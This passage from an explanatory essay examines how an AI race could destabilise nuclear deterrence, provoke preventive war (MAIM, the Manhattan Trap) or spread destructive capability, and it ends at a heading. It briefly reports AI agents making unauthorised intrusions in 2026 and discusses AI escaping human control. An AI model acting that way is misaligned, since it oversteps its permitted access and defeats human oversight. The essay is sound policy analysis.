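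**Delegated launch.** In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if AI-guided drones made assassination easier, the country might give launch authority to more people. An enemy could then gain less by killing the president, but more people could launch by mistake or without permission. Britain already delegates in a limited way. If a submarine commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens a letter from the prime minister, which may tell him to retaliate.

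**Launch on warning.** A government can also plan to fire its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, before the attack can destroy them. But a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so leaders would have very little time to check whether the warning was real. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer had made a mistake and reported a malfunction.

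**Automated retaliation.** During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Experts disagree about some of the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

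Because Perimeter required an explosion and left the last decision to a person, a false radar warning alone would not have launched anything. Goldstein and Salib describe a more dangerous system that would launch automatically unless somebody sent a coded message at regular intervals. A broken communications link could then start a nuclear war. They don't recommend such systems, but they think a country might build one if it was frightened enough of a rival's AGI. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two Americans who already argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack.

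### Confidence and restraint

Horowitz argues that a state's use of AI in its nuclear forces will depend on how much it trusts its second strike. A state that expects its weapons to survive can wait to check a warning, so it gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that expects to lose them in the first few minutes may decide the speed is worth the risk.

He thinks this may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the most important parts of the nuclear system. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Russia, which has weaker conventional forces and may rely on its nuclear weapons earlier in a war, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to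 find automation more tempting as well. Autocrats have another reason to want automation, because a machine is less likely than a soldier to disobey a launch order.

Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this, and the countries he compares differ in many other ways. He also gives reasons for optimism, namely that most leaders want to keep control of their nuclear weapons and that AI that recognised a missile launch sooner would give them more time to think. His article is about AI built for particular tasks, such as early warning, rather than AGI. But he says the threat to second-strike forces would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect.

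If he is right, a country that gets better at finding its rival's weapons also gives the rival a reason to automate them. The safety of the leading country's cities would then depend partly on the rival's software. An agreement might help, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that countries could promise to keep a human in every launch decision. However, he expects the states with the least secure forces to be the least willing to sign, because they have the strongest reasons to automate.

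### An experiment with automated threats

A country could also use an automatic launch system to threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of death wouldn't stop a computer from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more convincing.

They asked members of the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. People keep control of the weapons in one version, while in the other an AI system launches them automatically when Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions say that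 British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

Each member of the public read one version. Because the sample included only 117 MPs, each MP read both versions, in random order. The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
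|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% in both cases | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second survey of the public was a harder test because the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but they were not significantly more willing to give in to it.

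The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The detailed results are more mixed, because only the public found the automated threat more credible, and the second public survey found no clear effect on willingness to back down.

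Some of the effect may come from making the threat explicit. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that MPs took an explicit threat more seriously than an ambiguous one, whether or not the threat was automated. The experiment also told people that the system was switched on, whereas a government in a real crisis would have to consider that Putin might be bluffing. Even after being told this, between 42 and 47 percent of the first public sample supported defying him.

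The results still give a nuclear state another reason to keep an automatic system it built for protection. If rivals responded to AI by delegating or automating their launches, an attacker would have even less chance of disarming them, but a false alarm would be more likely to start a war. If, for illustration, these changes raised the chance of an accidental nuclear launch from 0.1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the risk over 20 years would rise from about 2 percent to nearly 10 percent, even if deterrence prevented every deliberate attack.

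## The view that the race would cause a war before anyone won it

A government could start a war because it believes that a rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage and that there is still time to stop the rival. It could do so even if the belief is false and enough of its nuclear warheads would survive to preserve its deterrent. So even if Fearon and Winter-Levy are right that deterrence would hold, a war could still start if leaders in Beijing, Moscow or Washington disagreed with them.

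States that feared a rival's coming advantage have in the past launched preventive attacks, which aim to stop a threat before it exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes this history and argues that AI would make such fears hard to resolve. Measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack could also lead both sides to expect to win, because the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy had already compromised its systems.

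### When a country that is behind would attack

Suppose that a country has fallen behind and puts the chance that the leader will gain dominance at 0.3. It rates the loss it would then suffer at 100, on an arbitrary scale, and thinks sabotage has a 0.5 chance of preventing it. The expected loss that an attack would remove is:

0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15

The laggard attacks if it expects losses of less than 15 from the attack. The table shows how changing one belief at a time moves that threshold.

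| What the laggard believes | Chance of dominance | Loss | Chance sabotage prevents it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 15 |
| The leader is pulling away | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Nuclear weapons will still protect it | 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The leader would treat it mildly | 0.3 | 40 | 0.5 | 6 |
| The leader's data centres are exposed | 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 27 |
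| The leader's data centres are well protected | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 3 |

These beliefs don't have to be accurate. If the true chance of dominance were 2 percent, an attack would justify losses of only 1, but a government that believed it was 30 percent would accept losses of up to 15.

Much of the expected cost comes from the risk of escalation. Suppose the attack itself would cost the laggard 5, in sanctions and limited reprisals, and a nuclear war would cost it 200. With a threshold of 15, it would attack if it put the chance of nuclear war below 5 percent. With a threshold of 30, it would attack if it put the chance below 12.5 percent. If it put the cost of nuclear war at 1,000, those limits would fall to 1 percent and 2.5 percent, so ordinary nuclear deterrence still restrains the attacker in this example.

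The fear of nuclear retaliation restrains a small attack less than a large one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival might expect to keep the war limited if it used cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few tactical nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would see less risk of full-scale retaliation. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because players in a war game don't risk their own cities.

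If the laggard waited a year, it might have better evidence and put the chance of dominance at 0.6, but the leader might also have protected its data centres, so that sabotage had only a 0.2 chance of working. The threshold would then be 12, lower than before, even though dominance looked twice as likely. A laggard that foresees this has a reason to act earlier, on the weaker evidence. The leader can foresee this too, and may hide its work, protect it or strike first.

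The example is crude because it compares attacking only with doing nothing. A real government could also steal the leader's model, build more warheads or bargain, and if it expected any of these to work, it would think the leader less likely to achieve dominance. Sabotage might only delay the leader, and the laggard would then have to attack again and run the same risk.

Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless, and Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either the United States or China doing that. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a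 shift in the balance of power, and they think an attack would become much more likely if one country's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, and an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this danger as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each major power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so each holds back. Each would also threaten sabotage if a rival seemed likely to lose control of its superintelligence.

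MAIM's name recalls MAD, but under MAIM a state threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone. Carrying out that threat means launching a preventive attack, possibly on a nuclear power's territory.

The response could start small. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, arranges the possible actions by severity:

- cyberattacks on AI training and data centres
- covert sabotage that is hard to trace
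- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- nuclear weapons, used against AI infrastructure or to disable electronics across a whole country

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks each step of escalation is much less likely than the one before it. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another in peacetime. But a missile strike on a civilian data centre would break with how nuclear powers have treated each other, and a government might not change its thinking in time to order one.

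MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that great powers will threaten sabotage and carry it out whether or not anyone designs a system around such threats. The recommendation is that governments make the arrangement more stable, because it gives the United States and China time to develop AI slowly and safely together. Someone could accept the forecast but reject the recommendation, for instance because they expect the sabotage to end in nuclear war.

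### How likely is it to work?

Delaney estimates how likely the forecast is by splitting it into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The roles could be different. Russia, for example, may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% |
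| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down because it does not want to risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney takes this as the chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer.

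The first premise depends on the length of the takeoff. If it were very short, China might not notice in time. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years would give China a reason to worry and time to respond. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so China might notice the progress but misjudge where it would lead.

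China would also have to distrust American promises. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, and could even train its AI to refuse to help overthrow it. In the worked example, if China believed the promise, it would expect a smaller loss and would accept less harm to prevent it. But China would know that nobody could enforce the promise once the United States was dominant.

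Delaney's case for the third premise rests mainly on American caution. The public has little interest in dominating the world and would care a great deal about a nuclear war. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI, so Washington could present the outcome as a mutual slowdown. Hawks might still see any concession as weakness.

Delaney's figures also imply a worse outcome that he does not calculate, in which damaging sabotage is followed by American defiance. Its probability is about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, where 0.4 is the chance that the United States doesn't back down). Defiance could mean anything from rebuilding the data centres to fighting a large war. These figures are one researcher's judgment, and the results are sensitive to small changes in them. Lowering each premise by ten percentage points reduces the 25 percent to 15, and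 raising each by ten increases it to 39.

### Unclear red lines

The critics' main complaint is that nobody knows what would trigger the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that under MAD the trigger is a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which are a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it.

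An AI project grows gradually. Even the obvious red line, the point at which AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement, would be crossed gradually. The leader could add computing power and train slightly larger models each month without giving its rival a clear occasion to act.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so the threats would probably come anyway. Delaney's survey of the debate draws on their reply and gives specific answers to the objections.

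One answer is that an unclear red line can still deter. No rule specifies exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. The laggard could also show its limits by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation before anything worse happened.

These answers work best when a mistake does little damage. A pilot who misjudges NATO's patience may lose one aircraft, and both sides have decades of experience with such incidents. The United States and China have no comparable experience of sabotaging each other's AI. A leader who mistook the first cyberattack for ordinary spying might continue the AI project, and the next warning would have to be more violent.

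### Hidden and protected projects

The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if sabotage would work, and the leader could try to protect its AI by moving it into underground data centres or spreading the training over many sites. Delaney replies that computing power is now concentrated in relatively few places, and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let the laggard catch up. The laggard could also tamper with the leader's AI, or merely claim to have done so. The leader might then be afraid to use the AI for military work, where it would most need to trust the system.

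Katzke and Futerman also argue that strict secrecy tends to concentrate the leader's project in a few guarded places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Spreading the project out protects it from missiles but gives spies and hackers more places to target.

Supporters of MAIM may therefore have to argue against security measures that otherwise seem sensible. Delaney lists some policies that would suit them, such as building data centres in remote areas, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and choosing less than the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what was going on and interfere without using missiles. But weaker security would make it easier for criminals and other states to steal the AI, and any government would find it hard to explain to voters why it had left its most important technology open to attack.

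### Retaliation

The laggard also has to fear the leader's retaliation. AI data centres support much of the economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to be limited could look like the start of a general war. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war, and an American commitment to respond severely to an attack would give China another reason not to launch one. Delaney considers such a commitment a sensible policy for anyone who prefers an American lead to a system of mutual sabotage.

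The answer again relies on gradual escalation. An attacker that begins with deniable cyberattacks can stop if the response is too fierce, and each step it takes shows that it is serious. But the leader can escalate too. If each government expects the other to back down at the next step, both may go further than they intended.

Even a successful threat would have to keep working for years. Delaney thinks the arrangement might fail if one side tried to reach superintelligence in secret, and that each side would be tempted to try if it could not check what the other was doing. Both would therefore need reliable verification. Without it, they would be acting on suspicion and might have to threaten sabotage more often.

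### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They take the first assumption from people who want the United States to win the race, and do not claim it is true.

If superintelligence could remove a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, and they would try either to keep up or to stop it. If their spies could steal the results, the United States would be funding its rivals' progress and would never gain the decisive lead. Security good enough to keep the spies out would give China and Russia a reason to attack.

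According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid this danger in only three cases, and each has a problem. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. It might hide the project, but spies could notice the project's enormous need for electricity, chips and skilled staff. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for anyone to risk slowing down for safety.

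The argument is weakest in the middle case, because a rival might see the data centres and still not know how capable the AI inside them was, especially if companies were already building similar ones for ordinary customers. The argument also assumes that governments understand the situation well enough to be afraid, and that they calculate well enough to act on that fear. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that policymakers take superintelligence that seriously. If they don't, both preventive war and an agreement to avoid the race become less likely.

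A country that escaped war would still face two other dangers. It could lose control of an AI system that was, by assumption, stronger than any army. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that racing makes it more likely. A decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop or test ways of controlling it. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

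### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Many people would agree that a race is dangerous and still consider it unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

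| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **You race** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose you think the other side will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. With these numbers, holding back is better whenever q is more than one in nine, about 11 percent, so you would need very little trust in the other side to choose it.

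The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone and winning. If that value were 9, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other wouldn't race. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would do better to race even if it fully trusted the other not to. People who expect a winner to control its AI and spread democracy will choose a high number, while those who expect war, loss of control or a coup will choose a low one, and the game can't show which expectation is right.

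Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington cares most about its own survival and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence, because 10 percent is less than 20. If inspections reduced the chance of Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent, the same government would stop, even if it cared no more about humanity as a whole than before.

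They are optimistic about such inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy. But Delaney describes AI infrastructure as closely tied to economic and military power. If he is right, inspection would be much harder, since the data centres that serve ordinary customers could also be used for the forbidden work.

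### The triple risk

Rendall and his co-authors divide the dangers of a race into three: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third could be far worse, in their view, because an AI that escaped human control could defeat both sides.

The risks also increase one another. A government afraid of losing will spend less time and money on safety research and be less willing to share what it learns. A race would also push governments towards automating military decisions, including nuclear ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who would rather risk catastrophe than fall behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

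Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it to solve safety problems. Rendall and his co-authors reply that this assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war, could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and would use the extra time for safety. They doubt the Trump administration would use it that way, since it has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would pursue the right goals.

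They think China is not yet clearly racing. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes, and China's public statements do not suggest a determined attempt to reach superintelligence first. They attribute American talk of a race partly to technology companies with an interest in it. But if the talk continues, China may start racing because it believes the United States already is.

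Their recommendation does not depend on a treaty. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, sharing safety research would not remove the fear that drives a preventive attack, which is fear of an American superintelligence that works as intended.

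### The United States and China in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the dangers of AI, but mostly the risk of accidents. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

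A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

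The AI incident channel that the US and China are planning could help prevent a war that starts when one side mistakes an accident for an attack. In 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government health portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power station, Beijing might take it for deliberate sabotage. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an agent gaining unauthorised access would be a likely reason to use the channel. But both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be before they used the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in the same article that any incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

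Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the United States and China had established the dialogue and expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two countries were still setting up the incident channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, as quoted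 in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

These promises would do little to reassure a government that feared domination. A person could approve every step of a disarming strike, and neither country has agreed to limit how far ahead it gets. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Neither country can verify a personal assurance, and it lapses when either man leaves office.

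Rendall and his co-authors had cited looser American controls on chip exports as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips.

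Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is still close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. He thinks this belief makes cooperation harder, but it also makes a preventive attack less attractive, because a country that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a war. If the chip controls worked well enough to end that belief, China would lose one of its main reasons not to attack.

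## The view that greater intelligence spreads destructive power faster than anyone can contain it

A country could win the AI race, avoid war with its rivals and still lose its cities to a few people using the same technology. Writers who fear this worry less about which government leads than about diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holder to other states, groups or individuals. They think greater intelligence, in machines or people, will speed up destructive discoveries, and that no government will be able to keep all of them to itself.

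### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and humanity has no way to uninvent a technology.

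Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need material that is very difficult to produce, but he imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. In that history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, could have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery for themselves, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal.

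The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
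- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in how the world is governed. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

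### Easy destruction and tempting first strikes

A technology can endanger civilisation by making mass destruction easy. The more damage one attack does, the less easy it has to be. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation.

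A technology can also endanger civilisation when only powerful states can use it, if it gives them a strong reason to attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy and missile launches were very hard to detect. Neither superpower could have counted on being able to retaliate, so each would have wanted to attack first, and fear could have led ordinary leaders to do so. The submarine sensors and cheap interceptors that Aschenbrenner and Pimpale expect from AI would bring the real world closer to this scenario, and Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that might have such an effect.

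Better attitudes would also help much less against easy destruction than against the danger of a first strike. If two governments trusted each other as much as Finland and Sweden do, neither would worry much about a first strike, even if it were possible. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy destruction by only 5 or 10 percent.

A simple model gives figures in the same range. Suppose the unknown number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation with some future technology lies between one and a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the chance of devastation by log₁₀(2) ÷ 3, or about 10 percentage points. If the range runs from one to a million, the reduction is log₁₀(2) ÷ 6, or about 5 points. But technology could easily give ten times as many people the means of attack,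 which would raise the chance by 17 to 33 points. Access therefore matters more than attitudes, unless somebody can change attitudes on an enormous scale.

### Attackers who don't fear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities, armies and their own survival to lose, and because the victim of a missile attack can usually tell who launched it. A small group may have nothing an enemy could threaten, and its attack may be hard to trace. A country attacked with an engineered disease might not know for months whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. It might also blame the wrong country, which could turn a terrorist attack into a nuclear crisis.

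Better detective work would solve only part of the problem. Bostrom points out that some people would attack even if they were certain to be caught. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose one in a thousand of them acquires the means each year and makes an attempt. If the police stop 99 percent of these attempts, an attack still succeeds about once every 12 years, and the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 80 percent.

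The estimate depends heavily on how often people who want to kill on that scale are also able to. Most people who want to destroy a city probably lack the patience, the training or the colleagues for a long technical project. But organised groups have sought nuclear and biological weapons, including al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. AI would be most dangerous here if it supplied the expertise that such groups have had trouble recruiting.

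Winning a contest between states would not remove this threat. A dominant United States might force Russia and China to give up their nuclear weapons, but it could not deter one of its own citizens by threatening to bomb Chicago. The easiest way to profit from its lead would be to let companies around the world use its most capable AI, but that would give more people access to dangerous knowledge.

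### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, immensely destructive procedures that almost anyone could follow and that would be almost impossible to control. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an imaginary planet to show how such a recipe could exist without anyone suspecting it. The planet has magnesium sands and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, so its inhabitants have hardly ever seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so one good spark could set the whole landscape alight. The idea would sound absurd to the inhabitants until one of them learned enough chemistry, and after that almost anyone could start the fire.

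Experts on Earth have made this kind of mistake. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to the American president during the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. He had taught physics and chemistry, but his experience was with ordinary explosives.

Nielsen thinks we can't rule out an easy catastrophe just because none has happened by accident. Nature explores possibilities at random, and even billions of years cover only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understands the subject can search where the dangerous possibilities are. This is the most direct reason to connect intelligence with catastrophe, since a capable AI would only have to make those possibilities easier to find.

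But the same reasoning applies to protective discoveries. Nielsen notes that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immunity people already have, so a vaccine could turn a recipe for ruin into a recipe for a minor illness.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such unavoidable dangers are extremely unlikely even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and supported open, aggressive scientific research, with limits only on obviously harmful applications. He now doubts that the world can follow that policy forever. Nielsen's planet and Bostrom's alternative history don't establish how likely such a recipe is on Earth, but they show that a long run of safe discoveries is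 weak evidence about discoveries of a new kind.

### Would smarter people be safer?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that using drugs and genetic engineering to make people more intelligent would speed up scientific progress, which would give the morally corrupt minority more effective ways to cause great harm. The enhanced scientists need not be malicious, because someone far less talented may be able to misuse a discovery once they have published it.

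Persson and Savulescu's solution is moral enhancement, which would use science to make people less inclined to harm others. But any dramatic moral enhancement would require a great deal of scientific progress, so delaying cognitive enhancement to avoid the danger would also delay moral enhancement.

Elizabeth Fenton replied that Persson and Savulescu overstate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits. If enhanced scientists could find ways to make people morally better, or to protect everyone from those who do not improve, failing to enhance could be the more dangerous choice. Her reply is persuasive if the protective discoveries come before the destructive ones or soon after them, but greater intelligence does not guarantee this. A method of causing a pandemic could come ten years before the vaccine, whoever discovers them.

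Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* offers historical evidence against Persson and Savulescu. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and the political scientist James Flynn found that scores also rose in many other countries. Over roughly the same period, international conflicts fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the early 2000s. This weakens the claim that smarter populations are generally more violent. But Persson and Savulescu fear a rare catastrophe caused by a small minority, and a few peaceful decades can't rule out a 1 percent chance of one each year. At that rate, a 50-year period would still pass without disaster about 60 percent of the time. The figures also stop before the war in Ukraine, and nuclear deterrence may explain part of the decline.

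In a 2009 online debate about intelligence enhancement, one participant said that smarter people would be better both at preventing disasters and at research that could destroy the world. He thought the protective effect was probably somewhat larger but wasn't sure. Another argued that the most serious risks come from the likely actions of moderately intelligent, well-intentioned people, so having more of them would make things worse. A third replied that the worst deliberate disasters of the past, such as genocides, came more often from whole societies going wrong than from individuals breaking the rules, and that smarter societies might be better at stopping such disasters.

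Participants in the debate also raised the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to catch bias in favour of the status quo. Under the test, anyone who thinks more intelligence would be harmful should say whether less would be beneficial. If they think less would also be harmful, they must explain why humanity happens to be at just the right level. One participant answered that courts, markets and governments have adapted to people as they are, so the speed of a change matters more than its direction, and a sudden change either way could do harm until institutions caught up.

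Greater capability does not by itself determine whether destructive power spreads faster than anyone can contain it. Suppose defences stop 99 of every 100 attacks. If greater capability makes attacks ten times as common, defences must stop 999 of every 1,000 to keep the damage the same. Whether they improve by more or less than that would depend on the technology and on who could afford it.

A later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), considers a more specific version of the objection, that amplifying human intelligence could also produce more researchers capable of building an AI that nobody can control. Its author works on such amplification and had always assumed it was good for humanity before several people raised this possibility.

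### Embryo selection as a route to a lead

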